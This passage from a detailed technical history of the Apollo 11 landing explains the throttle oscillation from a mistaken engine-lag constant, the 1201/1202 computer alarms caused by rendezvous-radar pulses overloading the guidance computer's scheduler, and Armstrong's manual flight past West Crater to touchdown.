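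The position of the accelerometers was part of the cause. They sat above the craft's centre of mass and about 4 feet (1.2 m) in front of it, so they moved up or down when the craft pitched. At a pitch rate of 14 degrees per second, they moved vertically at about a foot per second even if the craft as a whole was not rising or falling. The computer treated this motion as a change in the descent rate.

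A false change of one foot per second in the velocity reading upset the thrust far more than a click of the same size. With the craft upright, a click made the computer change the acceleration by 0.67 feet per second squared (0.2 m/s²) on the first pass. A false reading produced the same correction plus two additions. The computer projected the apparent acceleration slightly ahead to allow for delays, which added 0.40, and compared the desired acceleration with the one just measured, which added 1.00. In Schindwolf's equations, the first response is therefore 2.07 feet per second squared (0.63 m/s²), and the swings that follow span 5.9 (1.8 m/s²), equivalent to 3,000 pounds of thrust (13,300 N).

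The swings lasted because the software had the wrong figure for the engine's lag behind throttle commands. The accelerometers measured the speed gained since the previous reading, so if the throttle changed partway through the interval, they registered only part of the effect. The computer estimated the missing part and added it. For Apollo 11 and 12 the software used a lag of 0.2 seconds, but the real lag was about 0.075 seconds.

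Suppose the computer orders 400 pounds (1,780 N) of extra thrust 0.3 seconds after a reading. If the engine lagged by 0.2 seconds, half the increase would show up in the next reading, and the computer would correctly add the other half. With the real engine, about 62 per cent shows up but the computer still adds 50 per cent, so its estimate is about 50 pounds (220 N) too high. It cuts the thrust too far on the next pass, overestimates the cut in the same way, and raises the thrust too far on the pass after that.

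The wrong figure, a lag of 0.3 seconds, came from the specification for the connection between computer and engine. Nobody updated the specification when the engine improved. NASA's *LM descent engine time constant* (1970) encloses a letter from TRW, the engine's maker, which had reviewed its test records. When the engine throttled down from 40 to 25 per cent, it completed 60 per cent of the change in about 0.08 seconds. A computer model gave about 0.05 seconds for throttling up.

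Sorensen calculated how much of a disturbance would remain as time passed. If the engine had really lagged by 0.3 seconds, about half would have remained after one second and only 3 per cent after five. With a lag of 0.075 seconds, 84 per cent remained after one second and about 40 per cent after five. Meanwhile, the commander was still pitching the craft to steer it, which set off new swings before the old ones had died away.

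MIT corrected the lag and had the computer subtract the accelerometers' own motion. Schindwolf expected these changes, together with a smaller allowance for delays, to reduce the swings from 2,500 pounds to 300 or 400 (1,300 to 1,800 N). The memo also discussed doubling the 1.5-second constant in the descent law, which would have made the first swings about 30 per cent smaller but slowed the craft's response to clicks. Apollo 13 flew without the fixes, and Apollo 14 was the first landing to use them.

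### Whether the documented lag would have forced an abort

Eyles programmed the throttle routine. When he simulated an engine with the documented lag of 0.3 seconds, the thrust oscillated after a large throttle change. Allowing for 0.1 seconds of lag in the routine reduced the oscillation, and allowing for 0.2 almost removed it, so he left the figure at 0.2. Klumpp knew that the figure should match the documented lag but did not insist.

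Eyles credits this with saving the first landing. Klumpp's later analysis indicated that with 0.3 seconds in the software, the throttle on Apollo 11 would have been unstable, with each swing larger than the last. Eyles argues that the engine would eventually have jumped between minimum and maximum thrust, perhaps from as early as throttle-down in the braking phase. In his view, Mission Control would have linked this to the program alarms, which had a different cause, and an abort would have been inevitable. He invited someone with no personal stake to check the theory.

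Calculation supports the claim of instability. Sorensen calculated results for allowances of 0.2 seconds and zero. With an allowance of 0.3 seconds, the real engine lag and the other constants as flown, the same equations give swings that are each at least 10 per cent larger than the one before. The equations apply only to small changes, so they cannot show how far the swings would have grown before the engine's limits stopped them.

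A developer of NASSP, an open-source Apollo simulator, tried setting the figure to 0.3 seconds in the actual Apollo 11 program, running on an emulated guidance computer. According to an account of the test reposted by Lorenzo von Matterhorn, the thrust in P66 cycled between 10 and 50 per cent, and the descent rate rose and fell between about 1 and 5 feet per second (0.3 and 1.5 m/s). The developer levelled off at about 50 feet (15 m), judged the rest of the descent mostly by looking outside, and landed "with a bit of trouble" but fairly safely.

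The simulator did not include the engine's own lag, which would have made the swings smaller, or the false readings from pitching, which would have made them larger. The test therefore cannot show how bad the swings would have been on Apollo 11, but given its results, calling an abort "inevitable" is too strong. Armstrong could also have chosen to set the throttle to manual and land in P67, although that mode was hard to fly. He could not have returned from P66 to P65, which used a different throttle calculation and did not oscillate in the simulator. The developer still thought that a crew who had just been through the alarms might have aborted.

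## The 1201 and 1202 program alarms on Apollo 11

Just over five minutes into Apollo 11's powered descent, a warning light came on and the guidance computer stored the alarm code 1202. Four more alarms followed before Armstrong took over the steering. The codes 1201 and 1202 both meant that the computer had run out of room for unfinished work. Most of the excess load came from a radar that the landing did not use.

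### From a radar switch to lost computing time

The lunar module had a second radar, the rendezvous radar, for finding the command module after leaving the Moon. Its mode switch had three positions. In LGC, the guidance computer controlled the antenna. In AUTO TRACK, the radar followed the command module on its own. In SLEW, the crew pointed the antenna manually.

The Apollo 11 checklist called for AUTO TRACK just before the crew selected P63. Armstrong moved the switch to SLEW about two and a half minutes after ignition. This made no difference because both positions connected the circuits in the same way, although Fjeld's note in *The First Lunar Landing*, the annotated transcript by Jones (1995), treats the move as the start of the trouble.

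The antenna turned about two axes, each with a resolver, a kind of transformer whose output voltages depend on the angle. An electronic unit compared these voltages with an 800-hertz reference voltage from the guidance system and counted up or down until its count matched the angle. With the switch in LGC, the guidance system also supplied the resolvers' 800-hertz input voltage. In the other two positions, the input voltage came from a separate electronic assembly built by Grumman.

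A signal from the computer kept the two supplies at the same frequency but did not line up their peaks. According to Eyles, the offset between them depended on when the computer began sending that signal, and it then stayed constant. If the offset was near 90 or 270 degrees, the resolver voltages did not correspond to any angle, so no count could match and the counting units kept counting. Apollo 11 evidently had an offset near one of these values. With a different offset, the same switch position would probably have done less harm.

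Each count sent a pulse to the computer, which added one to a number in memory or subtracted one from it. This took one memory cycle, or 11.72 microseconds, and the computer could do nothing else in that time. At the maximum rate of 6,400 pulses a second from each of the two units, the loss was

2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 s = 0.15 s in every second

or 15 per cent of the computer's time. In a two-second guidance cycle, it came to 0.3 seconds.

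The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a memo that George Cherry sent to NASA two weeks after the landing, puts the actual loss at about 15 per cent most of the time. Eyles recalls that the programmers assumed about 13 per cent, which fitted what they had observed.

According to NASA's report on the mission, the radar pulses had the highest priority of all. Each one interrupted whatever program was running, so other work had to wait. This contradicts Jones's commentary, which says that the computer identified the radar data as unimportant and ignored them.

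### How the computer scheduled its work

The computer had one processor, which could run only one job at a time. A program called the Executive, designed by Hal Laning at MIT in the mid-1960s, switched the processor between jobs. Programmers assigned each job a priority, and the Executive always ran the waiting job with the highest priority. If a higher-priority job arrived, the Executive suspended the current job and resumed it later. Laning could have given each function a fixed slice of time instead, but such a system fails as soon as one function overruns its slice.

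The computer had eight "core sets" of 12 words each for storing the half-finished results of suspended jobs, and every job needed one. Jobs that used vector and matrix arithmetic also needed one of five "vector accumulator areas" of 43 words each. The two kinds of storage together took up 311 of the computer's 2,048 words of changeable memory. A job kept its storage until it finished. If a new job needed a vector area and none was free, the computer raised alarm 1201. If no core set was free, it raised alarm 1202.

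The longest job in the landing, SERVICER, did the navigation and guidance. Every two seconds, a timer started a short routine that read the accelerometers and requested a new copy of SERVICER. Each copy updated the position and velocity, ran the guidance equation, sent commands to the throttle and autopilot, and refreshed the display, in that order. Because SERVICER was long, the programmers gave it a low priority so that short jobs, such as reading the landing radar or interpreting a keystroke, could interrupt it.

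The timer scheduled the next copy of SERVICER whether or not the last one had finished. If the work in a two-second cycle took 1.8 seconds and the radar pulses used 0.3 seconds, only 1.7 seconds were left for the work, and 0.1 seconds of it went unfinished. SERVICER had the lowest priority, so the unfinished work was usually the end of SERVICER. The next copy took a new core set and vector area while the unfinished one kept its own. After several such cycles, the storage ran out.

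The mix of jobs in the queue determined which code appeared. Five unfinished copies of SERVICER would hold all five vector areas but only five of the eight core sets, so a request for a sixth copy would produce a 1201. If shorter jobs had taken the other three core sets, a request for another short job would produce a 1202.

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory used this arrangement to work out what had happened. Only eight kinds of job could run during the landing, only three of them needed a vector area, and some could not run at the same time. The storage could therefore have run out only if the queue held several copies of the same job.

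### How much time the computer had to spare

The programmers had planned for an unexpected loss of computing time. They simulated every load they knew about, added an artificial drain, and adjusted the code until the landing programs could tolerate a loss of about 10 per cent. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* mistakenly describes this reserve of time as spare memory.

The actual margin changed during the descent. The figures below are from Eyles, who compares them with a loss of about 13 per cent.

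| Part of the descent | Spare time | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, before the landing radar locked on | More than 15% | None |
| Braking, after lock-on | About 13% | None |
| Braking, with an extra display running | 10% or less | Two |
| Approach (P64) | Less than 10% | Three |
| Rate-of-descent mode (P66) | More than in P64; no figure given | None |

Radar lock-on reduced the computer's spare processing time because it had to convert the landing radar's measurements into its own coordinates. Aldrin also used a display, verb 16 with noun 68, to watch DELTAH, the difference between the radar's altitude and the computer's estimate. The display updated continuously, which added another job to the queue.

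The times in MIT's event list fit this explanation closely. Aldrin called up the display 304 seconds after ignition, and the first alarm came 12 seconds later. He called it up again at 346 seconds, and the second alarm came 10 seconds later. These intervals are five or six guidance cycles, about long enough to fill the storage if nearly every cycle left an unfinished copy behind. The list shows a third request at 374 seconds, but no alarm followed, probably because a key release six seconds later came before the queue could fill.

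If the computer had only 13 per cent to spare after lock-on, as in the second row of the table, a loss of 15 per cent should have overloaded it even without the display. But it ran for two and a half minutes between the second alarm and high gate without another alarm, apparently with the display off nearly all that time. So either the loss was closer to 13 per cent, or the margin was a little better than Eyles estimates.

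### What a restart could clear

When the storage ran out, the computer did a software restart. The MIT memo rejects the simpler remedy of dropping the lowest-priority job, because a low-priority job could still be essential. During the landing, that rule could have discarded SERVICER and the guidance along with it.

A restart went as follows:

1. The computer lit the program alarm light and stored the code.
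2. It stopped every job and emptied the queue.
3. It looked in a set of tables for the essential jobs and the last point at which each could safely resume.
4. It restarted those jobs from those points. If the queue had held several copies of a job, it restarted only the newest.

The programmers had added the restart points about a year before Apollo 11, after being asked for landing software that would keep working if the computer was switched off and on again. They were mainly concerned about power interruptions and hardware faults. They had to place each restart point so that repeating the steps after it would do no harm. To add one to a stored number X, for example, a program would calculate X + 1, store the result somewhere else, mark a restart point, and only then copy the result back into X. If the computer restarted during the copying, it would repeat the copying but not the addition.

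MIT's simulator had a button that forced a restart, and the programmers sometimes pressed it at random during simulated flights to look for mistakes. Once the restart protection worked, the flight always continued.

In the braking phase, a restart removed both the backlog and the cause of the overload. It cleared out the old copies of SERVICER, and it ended Aldrin's display because the programmers had not marked that as essential. The computer returned to the normal P63 display, and the remaining work fitted into the time available.

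In the approach phase, the computer had no optional display to drop. Part of the added load was the calculation that let the commander move the landing point, which belonged to the essential guidance work and so came back after every restart. The storage filled again, and the alarms continued:

| Alarm | Time after ignition | Program | Approximate altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1202 | 316 s | P63 | 34,300 ft (10,450 m) |
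| 1202 | 356 s | P63 | 28,500 ft (8,700 m) |
| 1201 | 552 s | P64 | just under 3,000 ft (900 m) |
| 1202 | 578 s | P64 | 1,200 ft (370 m) |
| 1202 | 594 s | P64 | 770 ft (235 m) |

The times are from MIT and agree with those in NASA's report to within about a second. Eyles gives the last altitude. The others are estimates from MIT's event list, the crew's altitude calls and the descent rate. The first altitude is the computer's figure before it had used any radar data. The radar reading was about 2,600 feet (790 m) lower.

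The first alarm in the approach phase came 45 seconds after the phase began. Armstrong had the mode switch in attitude hold for ten of those seconds to test the manual steering. This reduced the computer's load and may have delayed the alarm.

NASA found that the alarms did not degrade any guidance or control function, and the flight data support this. The engine throttled down 386 seconds after ignition, half a minute after the second alarm and two seconds later than predicted. The craft reached high gate at 7,129 feet (2,173 m), descending at 125 feet per second (38 m/s), both slightly lower than predicted but within limits. In the radar data, DELTAH did jump briefly during two of the alarms, apparently because the computer had not finished reading the radar.

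It also helped that SERVICER did navigation first, because the estimate of position and velocity was then the part least likely to suffer when a copy did not finish. Commands to the autopilot came later. Klumpp later found that if the loss of time was intermittent, an old copy of SERVICER that had stopped while sending attitude commands could start again and send the autopilot commands that were no longer appropriate. NASA's findings suggest that this had no noticeable effect on Apollo 11.

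### How Mission Control ruled on the alarms

Mission Control had a ruling ready because controllers had wrongly aborted a simulated landing over a computer alarm a few weeks before the flight. The alarm was a 1201, according to the memoir of flight director Gene Kranz, which Jones cites.

According to collectSPACE (2016), Kranz then told Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, to write down every alarm that could occur. Bales passed the task to Jack Garman, a NASA engineer who supported him from a back room. Garman says in *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing* that the resulting checklist was written in pencil and that he kept it under the Plexiglas on his console.

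The review had classed a 1202 as a "go", meaning the landing could continue unless the alarm came too often or the craft left its planned path. Eyles reports this condition but does not say how often was too often.

In Jones's transcript, Armstrong reported the first alarm and, 16 seconds later, asked Houston for "a reading" on it. In the back room, Garman said "go". Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs up, and later said he had been too scared to speak. Bales gave his "go" to Kranz, who approved it. Charlie Duke, the astronaut speaking for Mission Control, radioed, "We're Go on that alarm" 27 seconds after Armstrong's first call.

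None of them knew why the computer was overloaded. Eyles and his colleagues, listening in Cambridge, realised that something was taking up its processing time, but events moved too fast for them to advise Houston. The controllers judged the alarm by its effects. They had decided beforehand that the computer could recover from an overload, and they could see from the telemetry that the craft was still on course.

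The craft descended about 3,200 feet (980 m) while the crew waited for that first ruling. The same 27-second delay would have been far more serious later. At the fifth alarm the craft was 770 feet up and descending at 27 feet per second (8 m/s), so at a steady rate it would have descended about 730 feet (220 m) in that time. By then the controllers were answering much faster. When Aldrin reported the 1201, Duke took six seconds to reply that it was the "same type" and that they were still go.

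Mission Control also took over some of the monitoring. After the second alarm, Aldrin told Houston that "it appears to come up when we have a 16/68 up". Duke replied that the controllers would watch DELTAH for him, since they could read it from telemetry without adding the display job to the computer's load. Aldrin later asked Houston when the approach phase would begin, and Duke gave him 30 seconds' notice. In a note in Jones's transcript, Frank O'Brien suggests that Aldrin asked so that he wouldn't have to call up the display again.

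### What the crew could tell from the code

The alarm light did not show what was wrong. To see the code, Aldrin had to key in a request, and MIT's list shows 1202 on the display six seconds after the first alarm. (The list gives the request as verb 05, noun 09. Eyles gives the numbers as 90 and 50.)

The code identified the kind of storage that had run out, but it did not show what was using the computer's time, whether the alarm would come back, or whether the restart had lost anything important. In an account reproduced by The History Place, Michael Collins recalls looking up 1202 in his own checklist in the command module. Houston answered before he found the entry, which contained the words "executive overflow".

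The craft's behaviour gave the crew better evidence. The normal display came back after each restart, the backup computer's figures stayed close to the main computer's, and the engine throttled down on time. Aldrin's remark about the display was correct but incomplete. The display had pushed the computer into overload, but he had no way of knowing that the rendezvous radar had already taken most of the spare processing time.

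According to Jones's commentary, the crew had not met this alarm in their simulations, and no one had told them about the review of alarm codes. Aldrin, who regarded himself as the systems specialist in the cabin, later called this a flaw in communications and said he was "very much in the dark" when the alarm came up. The uncertainty especially distracted Armstrong, who spent much of the approach looking at the instruments instead of the landing site.

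### The checklist and the takeover

The crew set the radar switch as the checklist required, although some accounts blame them for leaving it in the wrong position. Eyles used to call the cause a "checklist error" but has since withdrawn that description. In his view, the radar was on so that it would be warm if the crew had to abort, and the AUTO TRACK and SLEW settings simply kept the antenna from moving needlessly. Neither setting should have affected the computer.

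Eyles traces the fault to the document that defined the electrical connection between the guidance system and Grumman's equipment. The document required the two 800-hertz supplies to have the same frequency but did not require them to be in phase. Engineers discovered the problem during launch-site tests of LM-1, the first lunar module to fly, and recorded it, but nobody corrected it.

The names of the switch positions have added to the confusion. The position for computer control was labelled AUTO on LM-1 and LGC on Apollo 11. Apollo 11's switch also had an AUTO position, which was labelled MANUAL on LM-1.

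The MIT memo attributes the alarms to poor communication. Some people knew about the radar circuit, and a great many knew what a 15 per cent loss of time would do to the landing programs, but they "never got together on the subject". According to the memo, hardware engineers could have prevented the alarms by going through the crew's checklist.

George Silver, an MIT engineer, knew about the circuit and had seen the radar connection produce wild counting during the LM-1 tests. He was watching the landing on television at home when he heard the alarms and remembered the earlier case. After more analysis in Cambridge, he reached MIT's representatives in Houston the next morning, less than an hour before Armstrong and Aldrin were due to lift off from the Moon.

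Armstrong said in his debriefing that he took over because of the terrain ahead. The scale on his window showed that the craft was heading for a spot just short of a large crater surrounded by boulders, and he saw that he could not stop early enough to find safe ground. His explanation differs from another common account, that he had to take over because the computer failed. He also recalled that the alarms seemed to be settling down as the craft approached 1,500 feet (460 m), although two more came below that height.

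The computer also kept stabilising the craft and controlling the engine all the way to the ground.

The mistake is easy to understand because Armstrong moved the mode switch to attitude hold about ten seconds after the fifth alarm, and no more alarms came. According to Eyles, attitude hold reduced the computer's work, and P66 reduced it further. Changing modes therefore probably prevented a sixth alarm, but Armstrong did it to avoid the crater.

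### Fixes and the variable guidance cycle

For the return to orbit, the crew set the rendezvous radar switch to LGC, which removed the mismatch between the two supplies. NASA changed the descent checklist for later flights. Eyles also wrote a software change, dated three days after the landing, for the next version, Luminary 1B. With this change, the computer held the counting units at zero if the radar was unpowered or its switch was not in LGC, so they could not send false pulses.

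Other changes reduced the normal load. The programmers built the DELTAH display into verb 57, the command the crew already used to accept radar data, so watching the number no longer required a separate job. They also merged a display job into SERVICER, so one fewer job needed a core set and a vector area. For Apollo 13, Klumpp added a way to skip an entire copy of SERVICER occasionally if the computer fell behind, which dealt with the danger from old attitude commands.

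MIT's simulator had not reproduced the false pulses. According to the memo, the tests would have revealed the overload if it had. To catch similar problems in future, the laboratory set up a board to approve simulator changes, with hardware engineers among its intended members. It also planned lectures by hardware specialists for the programmers and "what if" sessions between the two groups.

None of this removed the fixed two-second cycle. In the crew guide to the Apollo 13 software, Eyles still warned that the alarms would appear if the computer had too much to do or too little time to do it.

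Peter Adler and Eyles proposed a design they called variable SERVICER, in which each copy of the job would schedule the next when it finished. Two copies could then never be in the queue together, however slowly the computer was running. The other jobs would have higher priority, so they would all finish within the cycle, and a heavier load would only make the cycle longer.

In the earlier example of 1.8 seconds of work and a 15 per cent loss, the job would take roughly 1.8/0.85, or 2.12 seconds, if all the work happened once per cycle. A shortage of this size led to a pile-up and a restart with the fixed cycle, but the variable cycle would have delayed each round of guidance by about an eighth of a second. Even if the computer had lost half its time, the cycle would have stretched to 3.6 seconds and the guidance would have kept running, though the craft might not have flown well with commands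 that far apart.

The MIT memo describes two difficulties. Several routines relied on the cycle lasting exactly two seconds, and engineers would find it harder to check that the craft stayed stable if the time between measurements varied. The programmers dealt with the first by having the computer measure the length of each cycle and use that figure in the few calculations that had assumed two seconds. They got the design working in a test version of Luminary and showed that it could withstand very large losses of computing time.

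The variable cycle, like the hover prediction that Young suggested, came too late in the programme to fly. Later missions still needed more computing time because the programmers wanted to add a terrain model to help the landing radar over rough ground. Robert Covelli, another programmer, freed enough time by having the computer read the radar and the accelerometers at the same moment, and the terrain model flew on Apollo 15, 16 and 17.

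## Armstrong's flight past West Crater

West Crater, which made Armstrong take over, was about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) west of the centre of the planned landing area. Apollo 11 came down there because its computer had the wrong position before the engine lit. At the start of powered descent, the craft was about 21,000 feet (6.4 km) farther along its track than the computer estimated, according to NASA's *Mission Report* (1971). This shifted the landing point by about the same distance.

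### The error in position

Small pushes on the lander had added up during the previous orbit. NASA lists thruster firings, speed gained while undocking and inspecting the craft, a small velocity error left over from the burn that lowered the orbit, gas venting from the lander, and errors in the model of the Moon's gravity. Gene Kranz, the flight director, mainly blamed air left in the tunnel between the two craft, which gave them an extra push as they separated. In an e-mail that Jones quotes, Kranz recalls that most of the other effects cancelled out. Jerry Bostick, the flight dynamics officer, thought the Moon's uneven gravity also contributed. On later flights, Houston checked the tunnel pressure before letting the crew undock.

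The error in the craft's position showed up in its radio signal. The craft's path curved with the Moon's surface, so its direction changed slightly as it traveled. At 5,560 feet per second (1,700 m/s), a position error of 1,000 feet (305 m), or about 1/5,700 of the Moon's radius, changes the vertical speed by about 1 foot per second (0.3 m/s). NASA found a difference of about 20 feet per second (6 m/s), which matches an error of 20,000 feet (6.1 km). But crews had no keyboard entry for shifting the landing site until Apollo 12.

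The windows faced the ground in the first minutes of the burn, and Armstrong timed landmarks as they passed the marks on his window. The crater Maskelyne W passed about three seconds early, which at that speed put the craft about 16,700 feet (5.1 km) ahead of its expected position. He told Houston that the craft was "a little long". The computer did not receive these sightings and continued to use its own estimate.

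Armstrong saw the throttle-down, which came almost exactly on time, as a second sign that the computer had the wrong position. With the right position, the computer would have kept the engine at full thrust for longer, because the craft had less distance left in which to stop. He explained this in the crew's debriefing, which NASA's *Apollo 11 Technical Crew Debriefing* (1969) dates to 11 days after the landing.

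### From high gate to the takeover

The table uses NASA's event times. Some of the altitudes are estimates from the crew's calls.

| Time after ignition | Altitude | Event | Steering | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 507 s | 7,129 ft (2,173 m) | P64 begins | Computer | Computer |
| 528 s | about 5,000 ft (1,520 m) | Attitude hold, as a test | Armstrong | Computer |
| 538 s | about 4,000 ft (1,220 m) | Back to automatic | Computer | Computer |
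| 604 s | about 650 ft (200 m) | Accidental redesignation | Computer | Computer |
| 608 s | 600 to 650 ft (180 to 200 m) | Attitude hold | Armstrong | Computer, still in P64 |
| 617 s | 400 to 430 ft (120 to 130 m) | P66 begins | Armstrong | Computer, at the descent rate Armstrong chose |
| 755 s | Surface | Touchdown | Armstrong | Armstrong stopped the engine |

Sources differ slightly on the altitudes at which Armstrong took over. NASA puts the switch to attitude hold at about 600 feet, while Eyles puts it at 650. NASA has P66 starting at about 400 feet, Bennett's postflight analysis for NASA gives 410, and other accounts give figures as high as 430.

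When the craft pitched forward at high gate, Armstrong hoped to recognise crater patterns. He recognised none, because he was a couple of miles past the ground he expected to see. The simulator had not prepared him for this site either, because, as he and Aldrin recall, it used a made-up lunar surface (Jones 1995, *Post-landing Activities*).

At about 5,000 feet Armstrong switched to attitude hold, tried the steering, brought the attitude error needles back to zero and returned to automatic. He wanted to check that the stick worked before he had to depend on it. Fjeld, in a note to Jones's transcript, thinks Armstrong should have done this before high gate and that the alarms may have delayed it. If so, the test took ten of the 101 seconds he had between high gate and the takeover.

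The alarms left Armstrong even less time to examine the landing area. He said that he was concerned in this period with whether the landing could continue at all, and that he could not study the ground until the craft was below 2,000 feet (610 m). This was about a minute after high gate, and he took over about 40 seconds later.

Aldrin read Armstrong the angles for the window scale: 47 degrees near 2,000 feet, 35 at 750 feet (229 m), 33 at 700 feet (213 m), and 30 at 540 feet (165 m), just after the takeover. The angle had to fall as the craft became more upright, but the spot it marked on the ground also moved. According to Bennett, the scale first indicated a landing short of West Crater and later one in the rocks just beyond it. He attributes the shift to the changing angle, the sloping ground and the little time Armstrong had to look.

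Another cause, according to Fjeld, was that propellant sloshing in the tanks rocked the craft by one or two degrees per second, while the numbers Aldrin read out could be two seconds old. A rough calculation shows the size of the error. Just before the takeover, the craft was leaning back about 18 degrees, so a reading of 33 degrees meant a line of sight 15 degrees below horizontal. From an altitude of 700 feet, that line meets level ground about 2,600 feet (800 m) ahead. If the craft leaned back one degree more, the same reading would indicate a point about 200 feet (60 m) farther on, a third of the width of West Crater.

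Four seconds before Armstrong took over the steering, the computer moved its landing target in response to a click of the stick. Bennett learned from the crew that the click was an accident. It probably made little difference. Fjeld says that Apollo 11 still used the older click sizes, so a single click in any direction from 650 feet would have moved the target by about 90 feet (27 m). The computer also had time for only about two guidance passes before Armstrong took over.

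Armstrong first thought of landing just short of the crater, because a site near a large crater would be more valuable to scientists. After giving up that idea, he had to go left, right or over it. He and Aldrin discussed the choice with Jones in 1991. Stopping short would have meant landing on ground he could not see well, and Aldrin thought a turn to either side would have been "hairy". Flying over was the most natural choice, though Aldrin pointed out that it used the most fuel.

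### Over the crater

Armstrong reduced the craft's backward lean from about 18 degrees to about 6, so it kept braking, but about a third as hard. The recorded attitude shows that it was still leaning back, although his later description, that he "tipped it over like a helicopter", makes it sound as if he leaned forwards to speed up. At 6 degrees the craft would lose about 11 feet per second (3.4 m/s) of forward speed in 20 seconds. Aldrin's calls show the same loss, from 58 to 47 feet per second.

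For about the first nine seconds, the computer was still setting the thrust to reach its own target. Armstrong then started P66 and slowed the descent so he would have enough height to look for a landing place.

| Seconds before touchdown | Altitude | Descent rate | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 400 ft (122 m) | 9 ft/s (2.7 m/s) | 58 ft/s (17.7 m/s) |
| 114 | 300 ft (91 m) | 3.5 ft/s (1.1 m/s) | 47 ft/s (14.3 m/s) |
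| 93 | 250 ft (76 m) | 2.5 ft/s (0.8 m/s) | 19 ft/s (5.8 m/s) |
| 84 | 220 ft (67 m) | 3.5 ft/s (1.1 m/s) | 13 ft/s (4.0 m/s) |
| 55 | 100 ft (30 m) | 3.5 ft/s (1.1 m/s) | 9 ft/s (2.7 m/s) |
| 46 | 75 ft (23 m) | 0.5 ft/s (0.2 m/s) | 6 ft/s (1.8 m/s) |
| 15 | 20 ft (6 m) | 0.5 ft/s (0.2 m/s) | 4 ft/s (1.2 m/s) |

Armstrong remembered crossing the crater and its boulders at 20 to 30 feet per second (6 to 9 m/s), but Aldrin's calls show about twice that speed. Aldrin also told him that he was "pegged on horizontal velocity", meaning that the needle had reached the end of its scale, probably at 20 feet per second, not that the speed was dangerous.

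Once clear of the crater, Armstrong tilted the craft back 16 degrees for about 15 seconds, which removed most of its remaining forward speed. He chose a fairly smooth area between large craters and a field of boulders, passed over a smaller crater now called Little West, and landed about 60 metres (200 feet) beyond it.

The computer had to hold the descent rate without good radar data for about ten seconds near 220 feet, and again for four seconds closer to the ground.

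### Dust and touchdown

Below 100 feet (30 m), Armstrong could see rocks through the blowing dust and still judge his height reasonably well. But he had trouble judging his drift, because he had to pick out the stationary rocks behind the moving dust. He compared the descent to landing an aeroplane through a thin layer of ground fog, except that this fog was moving very fast.

Below about 30 feet (9 m), the craft began to drift backwards and to the left. Armstrong particularly disliked going backwards, since he could not see what was behind him. He stopped the backward drift with what he called "possibly spasmodic control motions", but he could not stop the drift to the left. He thought he had overcontrolled and flown this part erratically, but Fjeld counts only about four quick pitch movements, all well within what the craft was designed for.

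Aldrin suggested that the dust had caused the drift. The dust streamed to the left as seen from the left window, which could make a pilot think he was moving right and correct in the wrong direction. This is plausible, but the flight data show only how the craft moved, and Armstrong was not sure why the drift began.

The craft was descending at 1.7 feet per second (0.5 m/s) and moving left at 2.1 feet per second (0.6 m/s) when it touched down, both well within the landing gear's limits. Armstrong had planned to stop the engine when the contact light came on, but he neither saw the light nor heard Aldrin call it out, and the engine ran until about touchdown.

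### How much propellant was left

The crew had gauges that showed the percentage of propellant remaining, and a separate sensor that lit a red warning light when the level fell to 5.6 per cent. When the light came on, Houston started a 94-second countdown. When the countdown ended, Armstrong would have had to land within 20 seconds or abort. Duke's last call, "30 seconds", therefore gave the time left until that decision, and the tanks would have run dry about 20 seconds after it.

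NASA calculated that the engine could have fired for 116 seconds after the light came on. Armstrong landed about 70 seconds after it, which left roughly 45 seconds. A graph in the same report gives 43 seconds, and a separate postflight calculation gives 50. Bennett gives 40 to 50 seconds, and puts the landing 20 to 30 seconds before Armstrong would have had to land or abort.

The light probably came on too early. Fjeld says that sloshing propellant uncovered the sensor nearly 30 seconds before the propellant level fell to it. The weight of the remaining propellant supports this. Jones puts it at about 770 pounds (349 kg), of which about 100 (45 kg) was unusable. Hovering used about 9 pounds (4 kg) a second, so the other 670 pounds (304 kg) would have lasted about 74 seconds.

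Jones still gives the margin as 45 seconds, however, and the lower figure may be justified because NASA's 50-second calculation refers to the moment when one of the two oxidiser tanks would have run out. If the engine had faltered then, propellant in the other tanks would not have helped. The margin was therefore at least 40 seconds and perhaps as much as 75, but Armstrong and Houston had to act on the light that had come on early.

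Armstrong worried about this less than people on the ground did. He said in 2001 that he could have let the craft fall from perhaps 40 feet (12 m) in the Moon's weak gravity. In a later e-mail he explained that with his eyes at that height, the footpads would be 24 feet (7.3 m) up and would hit the ground at 16 feet per second (4.9 m/s). The landing gear was designed for 10 feet per second (3.0 m/s), the speed reached in a fall of about 9 feet (2.9 m). He was counting on the gear's safety margin, some leftover thrust and soft ground.

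### Where the automatic path was heading

Bennett estimates that Armstrong landed 1,100 feet (335 m) beyond and 400 feet (122 m) to one side of where the automatic path would have ended. The landing took 52 to 62 seconds longer than the predicted automatic one. Jones gives a difference of 36 seconds, but he compares the whole burn with the mission plan.

As a rough check, the forward speeds Aldrin called out put the touchdown about 3,200 feet (975 m) past the point where Armstrong took over. Subtracting Bennett's 1,100 feet leaves about 2,100 feet (640 m) for the automatic path. The 33-degree reading gives about 2,200 feet, which is 2,600 feet minus the roughly 400 feet the craft covered before the takeover. Jones attributes about 600 metres (2,000 feet) of the overshoot to manual flying, which fits these numbers less well.

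The only film of the landing came from a camera in Aldrin's window, which took six frames a second, so there is no recording of what Armstrong saw. For the fiftieth anniversary, a team at Arizona State University reconstructed the view from Armstrong's window, on the left. The team worked out the craft's path over the last three minutes from landmarks and the altitude calls, then simulated the view along it using detailed images and height data from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (Robinson 2019, *What Armstrong Saw*).

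In the reconstruction, the expected landing point is on the rocky northeastern flank of West Crater, 190 metres (620 feet) wide. This agrees with Armstrong's guess years earlier. The simulated view is fixed, though, and Robinson points out in *Flying the final approach to Tranquility Base* (2019) that Armstrong could lean and turn his head to see more.

The computer may not have been guiding Armstrong to the spot he saw through the scale. Fjeld cites a postflight analysis that put the computer's target more than 500 feet (150 m) to the west or northwest of that spot. The distances also suggest a target farther on. According to *Flying the final approach to Tranquility Base*, the safe site was still about 1,600 feet (490 m) ahead after Armstrong flew over the rocky flank. If the automatic path ended 1,100 feet short of that site, it ended about 500 feet past the flank, in the rocks beyond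 the crater that Bennett mentions.

Both places were poor landing sites. A few minutes after landing, Armstrong told Houston that big boulders surrounded West Crater for "one or two crater diameters", and he later said that many were probably more than 5 or 10 feet (1.5 or 3 m) across. Nobody knows whether the exact spot where an automatic landing would have come down had a gap large enough for the craft's four legs, so we can't be certain that it would have crashed.

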